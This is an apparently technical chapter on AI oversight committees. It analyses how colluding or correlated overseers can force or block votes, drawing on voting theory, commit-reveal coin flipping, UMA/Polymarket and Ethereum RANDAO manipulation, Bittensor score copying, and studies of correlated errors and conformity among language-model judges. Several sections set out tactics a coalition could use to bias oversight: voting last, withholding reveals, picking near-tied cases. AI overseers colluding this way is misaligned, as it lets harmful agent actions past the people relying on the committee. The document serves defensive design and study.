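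A high quorum makes it harder to change the default, which is the outcome if the vote fails. If the committee votes on whether to start an action, the default is inaction, which is usually safe. If it votes on whether to stop an agent that is already running, the default is to let the agent continue, and a quorum of seven lets three members keep it running. The operator should require the high quorum for the riskier option, however the question is worded.

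### A small bloc among divided voters

A coalition that can neither force nor block a decision may still settle most votes when the other members are split. Lionel Penrose analysed this effect in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Suppose that 91 of 101 voters decide by flipping a coin and the other ten always vote together. The ten need 41 more votes for a majority of 51. The coin flips give them 45.5 on average and at least 41 about 85% of the time, so a bloc with 10% of the votes gets its way in about 85% of decisions. A single voter alongside 100 coin-flippers gets their way in 54%.

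The bloc's advantage depends on its size relative to the square root of the number of coin-flippers, because the typical chance gap between the two sides' vote counts grows in proportion to that square root. A bloc equal to the square root wins about 84% of the time. With 10,000 coin-flippers, that takes only 100 voters, or 1% of the number of coin-flippers.

Small committees show the same effect. Suppose each honest member of the committee of nine is equally likely to vote either way on a hard case. With a quorum of five, a coalition of two gets its way 77% of the time, a coalition of three 89% and a coalition of four 97%. With a quorum of seven, a coalition of two can force an approval only 23% of the time but can block one 99% of the time.

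Honest overseers usually do better than guessing, and even a small edge weakens the bloc considerably. If each of the 91 other voters has a 60% chance of being right, a bloc of ten pushing the wrong answer wins about 19% of the time, compared with a 2% error rate for 101 honest voters of the same accuracy. A coalition that can choose its cases will choose those on which the other voters are closest to guessing.

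### Random committees

Drawing a new committee for each case, as EigenAI does, makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe, but a minority of the pool will sometimes be a majority of the committee. If a coalition holds a share α of a large pool and cannot influence the draw, the chance that it gets at least m of n seats is

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

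If 30% of overseers collude, a randomly drawn committee of nine has 2.7 colluders on average. Colluders hold a majority in 9.9% of draws. Under a rule that requires seven of nine votes, they have the three seats needed to block a decision in 53.7% of draws, but the seven needed to force one in only 0.43%. Over twenty draws, the chance of at least one colluding majority is 87.5%, and the coalition will almost certainly be able to block at least one decision under the 7-of-9 rule.

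The table shows what happens when the operator enlarges the committee and keeps the quorum at seven ninths.

| Committee size | Colluding majority, one draw | Colluding majority, at least once in 20 draws | Seats needed to block | Chance of blocking, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9% | 87.5% | 3 | 53.7% |
| 27 | 1.4% | 25.0% | 7 | 74.4% |
| 99 | 0.0016% | 0.03% | 23 | 94.6% |

Larger committees resemble the pool more closely. A coalition with 30% of the pool is therefore less likely to win a majority of seats, but more likely to be able to block a decision when that takes only 23 of 99 seats. Enlarging a committee reduces vetoes only if the share of seats needed to block is greater than the coalition's share of the pool, and even then the improvement can be slow. Under a two-thirds quorum, the same coalition can block 27% of nine-member committees and 20% of 99-member committees.

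The formula treats the pool as very large. When the pool is small, each colluder drawn leaves fewer in the pool, so committees with unusually many or unusually few colluders are rarer. If nine of the 30 overseers in the pool are colluding, the chance of a colluding majority on a committee of nine falls to 6.1%, and the chance of a block rises slightly, to 55.9%.

The risk also depends on how often the operator draws a committee. An operator who draws one committee of nine and keeps it for a year has a 9.9% chance of giving the coalition control of every decision. If the operator draws a new committee for each case, the coalition will control about one case in ten. Redrawing is safer when a few bad approvals are tolerable, but more dangerous when a single one would be a disaster.

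Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) favour drawing a larger panel on appeal and charging more for each appeal in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets. Suppose that a panel of nine decides first and a panel of 27 hears appeals, both by simple majority, and that honest members always vote correctly. If only the honest side appeals, the coalition must win a majority on both panels, which happens 0.14% of the time. If the coalition also appeals whenever it loses, the larger panel always makes the final decision, and the coalition wins 1.4% of the time. Both figures are far below the 9.9% for the panel of nine alone, but they depend on someone noticing the bad decision and paying for the appeal.

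### Members who do not vote

How much influence missing votes give a minority depends on how the rule counts them. Let T be turnout, the share of all power that takes part, including the coalition's. If a majority of the votes cast decides, a coalition can pass anything by itself when

α > T/2.

A quarter of the power is then enough whenever turnout falls below half. If approval instead requires a fixed share q of all power, whether or not it votes, low turnout no longer helps a coalition to force a decision. But it can now block when

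α > T − q,

since the remaining voters cannot reach q without it.

Suppose four honest overseers in the committee of nine time out, leaving three colluders and two honest members. If a majority of votes cast decides, the colluders can outvote the honest members. If passage requires a fixed quorum of five approvals, the colluders cannot pass anything on their own, but any one of the five remaining members can block a proposal.

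Leonardos and colleagues count a missing vote as a rejection and weight votes to try to reduce the damage. Each validator has a score that reflects its past votes, and the method suspends validators whose scores fall too low. In their examples and simulations, this made agreement more reliable even when more than a third of members did not vote properly. But a strategic coalition could exploit the method by voting correctly on routine cases, gaining weight while careless honest members lose it, and then using that weight on the case it cares about.

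### The Ukraine minerals vote

A real vote shows how hard it can be to tell what a large minority did. On Polymarket, a betting site, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Someone proposes the result, and if others dispute it twice, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote to decide it (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Holders get one vote for each token they have staked, or locked up as a deposit.

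In March 2025, a prediction market took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. About $7 million was bet. Between 24 and 25 March, the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the two countries had announced no agreement, according to Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The market paid out on "yes".

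Many users saw manipulation. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, the news account Wu Blockchain said that a "tycoon" had cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the total, through three accounts to settle the market falsely and profit from it. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identified a single wallet, BornTooLate.Eth, with about 1.3 million tokens. Both figures could be right if that wallet was one of the three, but neither report establishes that it was.

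UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack and said the service had worked as intended, CoinDesk reported. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, quotes a Discord statement in which a Polymarket team member conceded, "This market resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification." The clarification had said that it was too early to settle the market because there was no mutual agreement. The team member called the situation unprecedented and promised to prevent a repeat, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure".

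Under the voting rules, one holder probably did not decide the result alone. UMA's *Increase SPAT to 65%*, a proposal to change the voting threshold, explains that an answer at the time needed the support of half of all staked tokens. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, voters cast about 20 million in all, so "yes" needed at least 10 million. Other holders must therefore have supplied at least half of the winning votes. The large holder may still have been decisive, since "yes" might have fallen short without those 5 million tokens.

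Why the others agreed is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer, because UMA penalises the losing side. But the penalty for a wrong or missed vote is only 0.1% of the voter's stake, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the voting system. Fear of that penalty seems a weak reason to support a false result, and some voters may have read the question differently or had their own bets on the outcome.

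The evidence for a profit motive is also weak. CoinDesk found that the biggest winner in the market made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. The identified wallet's tokens would have cost over $2 million, and its owner had started buying them more than a year earlier. This doesn't rule out manipulation, because the owner could have bet through other accounts and can use the same tokens in many votes.

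### UMA raises the threshold

UMA's changelog for 8 May 2025 records an increase in the threshold from 50% to 65% of staked tokens. Its proposal described this as protection, since an attacker would need about two thirds of the stake instead of just over half. The change also made blocking easier. At 2025's average turnout of 92%, a group needed more than 42% of the stake to block a decision before the change and more than 27% after it. At the year's lowest turnout, 67%, those minimums were 17% and 2%.

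UMA acknowledged that more votes might fail. A failed vote goes to another round, and if the votes keep failing, UMA deletes the question without an answer. According to the proposal's estimate, the new threshold would have affected only six of the 291 requests in 2025. The proposal also reported that 13 of 14 votes that had failed in the previous year passed in the second round, with an average of 77% for the winning answer. UMA takes this as a sign that voters converge when they have more time. They may also converge because the first round shows them which side is ahead, and the voting figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

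*Recent Improvements to UMA's Optimistic Oracle* defends the system by saying that its voters reach the same answer in 99.6% of cases that come to a vote, but the post's calculation doesn't support this. People dispute 2% of all proposed results, and excluding disputes that are only about timing leaves 0.4%. So 99.6% is the share of *all* results that nobody challenges on substance, most of which never reach a vote.

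A second safeguard, a minimum of 5 million votes, would not have helped in the Ukraine case because the holder that Wu Blockchain described could have met it alone. Polymarket Guide notes that this minimum is fixed, so it becomes weaker as the total stake grows.

### Few wallets, and voters with bets

High turnout gives little protection if a few members hold most of the power. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest thirteen held more than 65%, enough to pass any result. Under the new threshold, the five could block anything. Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of the UMA votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. The true concentration could be higher, because one person can own several wallets. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) gives the same caution about its own data on who proposes and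 disputes results.

Many voters also have money on the outcome. Devor examined a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found that 36 had voters with active bets on the result, all of whom voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation found a much lower proportion, about one dispute in five, according to The Defiant. A vote that matches a bet does not prove dishonesty, since people bet on what they believe. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the votes in question had not changed any outcome. Polymarket argued that penalties deter false votes whatever other interests a voter has, but the penalty is 0.1% of the voter's staked tokens. A holder with $2 million staked would risk about $2,000, which could easily be less than the voter's bet.

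Influence can also come from outside the vote count. In a Polymarket market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, a holder with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they would vote "yes", and the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5% without any new news. Polymarket then clarified that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to "no". An operator who clarifies the rules while AI overseers are voting could have a similar effect, and should keep the votes as they stood before the clarification.

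## What a minority gains by voting last or refusing to reveal

Votes rarely arrive all at once, so if overseers can see the votes already cast, a coalition can wait until the honest members have voted before deciding how to vote.

In a plain vote, voting last helps the coalition hide its collusion but does not win it more decisions. In the earlier example, where two of nine members collude and the honest members misjudge 10% of proposals, a quorum of five lets through 2.6% of harmful actions whether the colluders vote first or last. Colluders who vote first must approve every harmful proposal to achieve this. If they wait, they need to approve only when three or four honest members have already done so, which happens about once in 40 harmful proposals, so an operator who compared voting records would find them more accurate than the honest members.

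A minority that votes last wins more decisions when the result should be random, such as when a committee draws lots to choose who reviews the next case.

### Random choices in a single round

Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced the standard model of this problem in 1985. In their model, each of n members sends a message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a result. The colluding members see every honest message in a round before they send their own. They also have unlimited computing power, so encryption is no defence. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) surveys the results that followed.

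Suppose the members flip a coin by each announcing 0 or 1, with the result set by whether the total is odd or even. Whoever speaks last decides the result alone. Taking the majority of the announced bits is much safer, because a bloc needs roughly √n of the n members to have much effect, as with Penrose's coin-flipping voters.

Ben-Or and Linial found a coin-flipping rule that withstands about n^0.63 colluders in a committee of n. It sorts the members into groups of three, takes the majority in each group, then sorts those results into threes and repeats. It beats a plain majority only in large committees. In a committee of nine, four colluders can decide every flip if two of them sit in each of two groups, but under a plain majority they would fail about 3% of the time.

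In 1988 Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved a limit on all such rules. If each of the n members sends one bit and both results are about equally likely, at least one member has an influence of order (log n)/n or more. A member's influence is the chance that the others' bits leave the result for that member to decide. A coalition somewhat larger than n/log n, built by recruiting influential members one after another, can force one of the results almost every time. That coalition's share of the committee shrinks towards zero as n grows.

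Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that some rules come close to this limit and withstand coalitions of order n/log² n. They proved only that such rules exist, and *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) later supplied one that a computer can evaluate efficiently. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) notes that, surprisingly, plain majority is not the best defence. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) proves that even when overseers send longer messages, such as detailed scores, some coalition of order n/√(log n) can force a result with probability close to 1.

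These results describe growth rates and omit constant factors, so they give no threshold for a committee of nine. The limits also apply to the best-placed coalition, and one of the same size with less influential members may achieve little. However, a rule counts as resilient if every result keeps some fixed chance of occurring, however small, and Dodis notes that a coalition may still bias such a coin almost completely.

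### Choosing a member over several rounds

Extra rounds help considerably. In Uriel Feige's 1999 method, each member publicly picks a bin at random, and only the members of the emptiest bin advance to the next round. The coalition can pick last, but if it crowds into one bin, that bin will be too full to be the emptiest. Suppose 300 of 900 members collude and there are ten bins. The honest members put about 60 in each bin, and the emptiest bin cannot hold more than 90 members. Honest members therefore make up at least about two thirds of it, the same share as in the whole committee. After a few rounds, the small group that remains chooses one member.

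If the coalition's share stays below a fixed fraction that is less than one half, an honest member wins with a probability that does not shrink as the committee grows. That probability may be small, and it falls towards zero as the coalition approaches half. Michael Saks showed that no method works at one half, however many rounds it has. Feige's guarantee also assumes that the coalition recruits nobody after the draw begins, so it does not protect against someone who can bribe the winner afterwards.

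An honest member can win a draw that a coalition has biased. Dodis reports a theorem that applies to every method in this model. If a result has probability p when everyone is honest, some coalition with a share α of the members can raise that probability to at least p^(1 − α). With 30% of the members, the right coalition can raise the chance of its preferred result in a fair coin flip from 50% to 62%, or the chance that a particular one of 100 members wins from 1% to 4%.

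### Commit–reveal and the member who stays silent

Encryption can remove the advantage of seeing other votes. The usual method is *commit–reveal*, in which members first commit to a hidden vote and later reveal it.

Suppose overseers A, B and C must choose at random which of them reviews a case. Each picks 0, 1 or 2. They add up the numbers and divide by three. A remainder of 0 selects A, 1 selects B and 2 selects C. In the commit step, each overseer publishes a hash of its number combined with a long random string. Without the string, anyone could hash 0, 1 and 2 and see which matched. In the reveal step, each publishes its number and string, and the others check them against the hash.

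No member can change its number after seeing the others, but C can refuse to reveal its own. Suppose C wants A to get the case because A is the most lenient reviewer. A reveals a 1 and B reveals a 2. C's hidden number is 1, which would bring the total to 4 and select B. If C stays silent and the others add only their own numbers, the total is 3 and A gets the case. C succeeds if either total selects A, so A's chance of getting the case rises from 1/3 to 5/9. Starting again without C also gives A a 5/9 chance, because C can refuse to reveal whenever the first total doesn't select A and so get a second draw.

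The same gap affects ordinary votes if members earn credit for siding with the majority. A member can wait for the others to reveal their votes, then reveal its own only if it sided with the majority.

### Why some bias remains without an honest majority

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can eliminate this bias if half the members may be dishonest. The proof begins with two parties who flip a coin by exchanging messages for r rounds. At every point, each party has a fallback, which is the result it would announce if the other stopped sending messages. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message but must usually agree by the end, so the successive messages must bring them into agreement.

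A dishonest party can exploit this by working out its own fallback in some round. If it likes the value, it sends one more message, so that the other party's fallback moves towards the same value. If not, it quits immediately. Cleve averages the effect of 4r + 1 such strategies and finds that at least one shifts the probability of a result by ε/(4r + 1) or more, where ε is the chance of agreement minus one half. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, and some party can shift the probability of a fair coin's result by at least 10 percentage points in a one-round protocol and 1.2 points in a ten-round protocol.

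For a larger committee, the proof treats each half as one party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state the general limit in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* as a bias of order 1/r, where r is the number of rounds. More rounds reduce the bias but cannot remove it. The party that quits does not have to break any encryption.

The theorem does not apply if fewer than half the members are dishonest. Cleve cites protocols that, given suitable encryption, make the bias negligible in that case. C's advantage in the example therefore comes from a weakness in simple commit–reveal, which a designer can fix. However, honest members who go offline also reduce the honest majority. If four colluders in a committee of nine withhold their votes and one honest member loses its connection, five votes are missing. Random selection can also produce a committee with a colluding majority, as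 the previous section showed.

### Ways to deal with unopened votes

If everyone trusts an operator, it can collect sealed votes and draw lots itself, and none of these problems arise. Without such an operator, designers have several options.

Designers can penalise members who do not reveal their votes, or replace a missing vote with a default. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) randomises the order in which members reveal, so that no member can plan to be last. Under threshold decryption, any k members can jointly decrypt all the votes, so one member cannot block the reveal by refusing. With nine members and k = 5, four colluders cannot read the votes early, and the five honest members can decrypt them without the colluders' help.

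A *verifiable delay function* takes a set time to compute, even on many machines at once, but anyone can check its answer quickly. If the committee feeds its combined numbers through one, the result appears only after the deadline for contributing. Cleve's argument assumes a quitter can work out its fallback before deciding whether to continue, and the delay prevents that.

| Repair | Effect of refusing to open | Remaining weakness |
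|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The member loses money or standing | A coalition may accept the loss in an important case, and honest members with bad connections pay too |
| Default vote | A preset vote replaces the hidden one | The member can still choose whichever of the two it prefers |
| Random opening order | Useful only near the end of the order | Four colluders among nine still hold last place 44% of the time |
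| Threshold decryption | None, if k other members open the votes | Any k colluders can read votes early, and n − k + 1 can keep them all closed |
| Delay function | The member must decide before it knows the result | Much faster hardware defeats it, and it protects random draws but not votes |

Threshold decryption has the same trade-off as a quorum. With k = 5, the colluders can block decryption of the votes if one honest member is offline. Lowering k to 4 would prevent this but let them read every vote in advance.

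### Ethereum's random beacon

Ethereum's public lottery has the same gap. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 twelve-second slots and assigns each slot to a validator, who may propose one block. Each block mixes a new value into a shared random number called RANDAO. The validator's secret key determines that value, so the validator can publish or withhold it but cannot change it. The random number at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

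A pool of validators that controls the last two slots of an epoch can publish both blocks, either one or neither, and can calculate in advance which proposers each choice would select. With the last k slots, it has 2^k options. The pool loses the reward for each block it skips, so it gains from skipping only if the resulting selection gives it enough extra slots to make up for the loss.

In *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) computed the best strategy with a Markov decision process, the method described earlier for mining. They assumed that one pool was strategic and all other validators were honest.

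| Pool's share of stake | Share of slots in which it proposes | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |
| 45% | 48.49% | 7.8% |

A pool of any size gains something, but the gains are small because opportunities are rare. A pool with 20% of the stake controls the last slot in one epoch out of five and the last two slots in one out of 25.

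A pool can do better if it also removes other validators' blocks. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, consider an epoch in which an honest validator has the last slot and the pool has the slots just before and after it. The pool builds its first block in secret and has its own validators vote for it during two slots, which gives it a weight of 2α. It then publishes a second block on top, which earns a bonus of 0.4 for being on time. The honest branch has a weight of 1 − α, so the pool wins if

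2α + 0.4 > 1 − α,

that is, if α exceeds 20%. The honest block drops out, and its contribution to the random number drops out with it. Combined with skipping, this can roughly double the pool's gain in extra slots.

An average gain is also a poor measure of what a coalition can gain when it cares about one particular draw. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) studies validators who collude temporarily because they foresee a valuable slot. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a forum post on this attack, a coalition with 33% of the validators could secure a chosen slot 99.5% of the time. It waits for a favourable position several epochs before the chosen slot, then uses each draw to keep such a position until the slot arrives. A coalition of overseers that wanted to review one specific case would have the same motive.

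The gain also depends on the reward structure. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) accounts for the income that validators earn from choosing and ordering transactions. In one illustrative model, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a large bonus. A pool with 30% of the stake then gains about 10% from manipulation, twice as much as when every block pays the same. Longer epochs reduce the gain in every model tested.

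They also designed a penalty for missed blocks that grows towards the end of the epoch, where skipping a block can influence the draw. Missing the last slot costs eight times as much as missing the eighth from last, and several misses together cost more. A high enough penalty makes honesty nearly optimal for pools with 5% to 10% of the stake, the range they tested. Small honest validators miss 1% to 2% of their slots, mostly at harmless moments, so they would lose less than under a flat fine of the same size.

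So far nobody seems to be exploiting the beacon. Alpturer and Weinberg examined about 125,000 epochs and found no unusual number of missed blocks near the end of an epoch, and Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant traces of exploitation either. Validators may consider the profit too small to risk their reputation. Alpturer and Weinberg also don't rule out a more careful strategy that leaves no trace.

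### How Bittensor combines validators' scores

Bittensor comes closer to AI oversight because its validators score AI services. It runs separate markets, called subnets, for tasks such as translation or answering prompts. The scores determine how much each model's operator, or "miner", earns.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the network combines validators' scores. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Validators with only 40% of the stake gave 0.9, but those with 75% gave at least 0.6, so the 0.9 counts as 0.6.

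A coalition with less than half the stake therefore cannot raise a miner's score above what other validators support. But it can lower one, because the rule cuts only high scores. If everyone else gives 0.6 and a coalition with 40% of the stake gives zero, the miner's stake-weighted total falls from 0.6 to 0.36. However, *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation that develops the network, shows under simplifying assumptions that a validator who scores a miner below the consensus earns less that round.

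The same incentive explains the score copying described earlier. Opentensor proposed hiding new scores for a time and tested the idea on historical data from 30 subnets. The test included an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus.

On 20 of the 30 subnets, hiding scores for long enough, up to about 23 hours, pushed the copier's return per unit of stake below the median validator's. A below-median return may still be worthwhile, because validators keep an 18% commission on the earnings of stake that others entrust to them. Opentensor calculated that a copier would do better to hand its stake to another validator only if its return fell below 82% of the median, which happened on none of the subnets. The comparison also leaves out the cost of evaluating miners, which a copier avoids. On most subnets, hiding scores for more than about six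 hours brought little further benefit, and it delays the recognition of good new miners.

Early versions of Bittensor's commit–reveal also had the gap described above. Validators had to reveal their scores themselves, and in Opentensor's design, if one didn't, its previous scores stood. According to *Commit Reveal*, a page of Bittensor's documentation, validators could wait for the others to reveal and then decide whether revealing their own scores would help or hurt their standing. The current version removes that choice by encrypting scores so that not even the validator that submitted them can decrypt them until Drand, an independent network, publishes the key at a set time. The blockchain then reveals all the scores automatically. The feature is off by default, and each subnet's owner decides whether to use it.

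Encryption hides scores from outsiders, but validators who trust one another can still share them privately before submitting, so one validator can do the work and the rest can copy its scores.

### How few wallets hold the stake

Since votes count by stake, the protection against minorities depends on who owns the stake. Lui and Sun analysed 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together reach 51%. These figures include miners as well as validators, although only validators score. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% in the median subnet. The data end just before a major change to how the network values subnets, so the concentration may be different now.

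Validators' income correlated strongly with their stake, at roughly 0.80 to 0.95, and less strongly with their measured performance, at about 0.50. Lui and Sun suggest paying more for performance, partly to discourage copying. But they measure performance by how well a validator's scores agree with the consensus, and Bittensor explains that copiers do especially well on that measure, so paying more for it could encourage copying.

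They also propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The calculation assumes that owners wouldn't move their stake, but a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets.

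## How large the coalition really is: shared errors, conformity and collusion among language models

Every threshold so far depends on α, the coalition's share of the power, but an operator cannot find α from a list of members. Nine overseers from nine companies may all approve the same bad action because they misread it in the same way, follow whoever speaks first, or each leave the checking to the others. In each case, they vote much as they would if they had colluded, even though they made no plan.

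Members can act as one for four different reasons, and a different comparison isolates each of them:

| Cause | What happens | Comparison that isolates it | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Members working separately make the same mistakes | Sealed votes against known answers | Strong, across developers |
| Conformity | A member gives up its own answer for the group's | A member's vote before and after it hears the others | Strong, but rates differ widely between models |
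| Free-riding | Each member checks less because others are present | One agent alone against a team of the same model | Clear in one programming task, weaker elsewhere |
| Planned collusion | Members coordinate on a goal of their own | The same group with and without a private channel | Clear when prompted; weak in unprompted experiments, though incidents have occurred |

### Effective votes

The usual measure of shared error comes from survey statistics. Let k be the number of members (not the quorum, as in earlier formulas) and φ the average correlation between two members' errors. If φ is 0, one member's mistake reveals nothing about another's. If φ is 1, they all go wrong on exactly the same cases. Correlation multiplies the variance of the committee's average error by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the committee is only as informative as

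k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. This is its number of *effective votes*. Nine judges with φ = 0.4 have 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Adding members barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/φ, which is 2.5 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2024 and 2025. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

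Even when all nine judges gave the same label, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Choosing models from different developers did little to help. Two judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. The most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent judges.

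The nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguous questions might explain some of the correlation but not all of it. The result also held on two other sets of language questions and on a task in which judges picked the better of two chatbot replies. All of these tasks offer a few fixed answers, so the correlation could differ when overseers review long records of an agent's actions.

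### What an average correlation leaves out

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, objects that the number of effective votes does not always show where an extra check would help. Seven judges assessed 3,241 programs without running them. Their average correlation was 0.28, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, although the number of effective votes did not measurably change.

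The entire gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Changing one vote cannot reverse a wider majority, so an operator could run the extra check only on 4–3 splits and still get the full benefit of replacing one vote.

However, 370 of the panel's 569 wrong decisions had wider margins. Shared errors tend to produce such margins, so checking only the close votes would miss many cases where the members fail together. The partial tests alone were also more accurate (87.6%) than the panel, even after Shu used them to replace a vote from the majority side (85.6%). That comparison favours the tests somewhat, because a program was defined as correct if it passed the full set of tests. Even so, an operator with a mechanical check that is easy to run should try it before adding another judge.

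Committees with the same number of effective votes can also differ greatly in how often they approve something harmful. Suppose each of nine overseers wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. One committee has three copies of each of three models, and the models err independently. Another has nine different models that usually err independently, but on a quarter of actions a common influence makes all nine vote alike. The average correlation is 0.25 in both committees, so both have three effective votes.

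| | Three models, three copies each | Nine models with a common influence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved, quorum of 5 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Harmful actions approved, quorum of 7 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Raising the quorum from five to seven makes the committee of copies 28 times safer but makes the other committee almost no safer. An operator choosing a quorum needs to know how often many members err at once, which can't be determined from the average correlation.

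### The honest quorum problem

He and Yu build their theory around these joint failures. The *honest quorum problem* arises when the rule-abiding but mistaken validators described earlier are numerous enough to meet the quorum. He and Yu propose three separate allowances:

- **f** is the largest number of hostile members.
- **e** is the largest number of other members that would wrongly approve the same invalid change.
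- **u** is the largest number of non-hostile members whose support for a valid change would be missing, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or give an answer that the system cannot count.

The operator estimates e and u from cases with known answers, at a chosen level of confidence. An e of 3 at 99% confidence means that more than three such members wrongly approve the same change at most 1% of the time.

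For n members and a quorum of q, the allowances lead to three conditions:

| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| q > f + e | No invalid change passes |
| 2q − n > f | Two conflicting changes cannot both pass |
| q ≤ n − f − u | Valid changes can pass |

The conditions on invalid and valid changes extend the earlier arithmetic of forcing and blocking. The condition on conflicting changes is the classical rule that any two quorums must share an honest member. This condition does not involve e, because a member that makes an honest mistake still signs only one of two conflicting decisions.

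In a committee of 13 with f = 2, e = 3 and u = 2, the quorum must be at least 6 to keep out invalid changes and at least 8 to prevent conflicting decisions. A quorum above 9 could block valid changes, so the operator can choose 8 or 9. If a trusted program counts the votes and announces one result, the minimum of 8 is unnecessary, and any quorum from 6 to 9 works.

Now suppose that seven of the eleven non-hostile members are copies of one model. If that model makes mistakes more often than the operator can tolerate, e rises to 7. The quorum must then be at least 10 to keep out invalid changes but at most 9 to let valid ones through, so no quorum works. In the worst cases, the two hostile members and the seven copies vote the same way, forming a bloc of nine out of 13.

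Adding a member that does not share the flaw and reliably supports valid changes would make a quorum of 10 possible. Adding an eighth copy would make matters worse, because the committee would need a quorum of at least 11 but could reach only 10. He and Yu prove that if the copies can meet the quorum by themselves, the chance of approving something invalid is at least the chance that they all make the same mistake, however many more copies the operator adds. They also prove that counting votes cannot guarantee a correct decision without further support, such as a reliable mechanical check, independent evidence or a measured limit on shared mistakes.

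Kohli's results show how large e can get. All nine judges gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 1,000 items, or 2.9%. An allowance meant to hold for 98% of such items would therefore have to include every judge, and no quorum could then keep out the errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so e may be smaller for routine proposals. But He and Yu warn that an estimate based on an average workload does not hold against an adversary that can choose its cases. They recommend repeating the measurements about every 30 days and whenever a model, its tools or its sources change.

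### Giving in to the group

An overseer may reach the right verdict alone and then drop it after hearing the others. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked four openly available models to complete factual statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Each model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. On questions it had first answered correctly, Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. A single peer changed at most 10% of answers.

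These rates depend heavily on what the model can see. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions when it could see its first answer, and on 89% when Ni and Zou hid that answer.

They also examined the models' internal activity for the unspoken middle step of the reasoning, in this example Spain. In all four models, agents that had adopted the peers' answer still showed traces of their original middle step, even with the first answer hidden. These traces suggest that some of the agreement was only verbal, though they do not establish that the agents privately believed the right answer. A committee that counts votes after a discussion may therefore overestimate how many members were persuaded.

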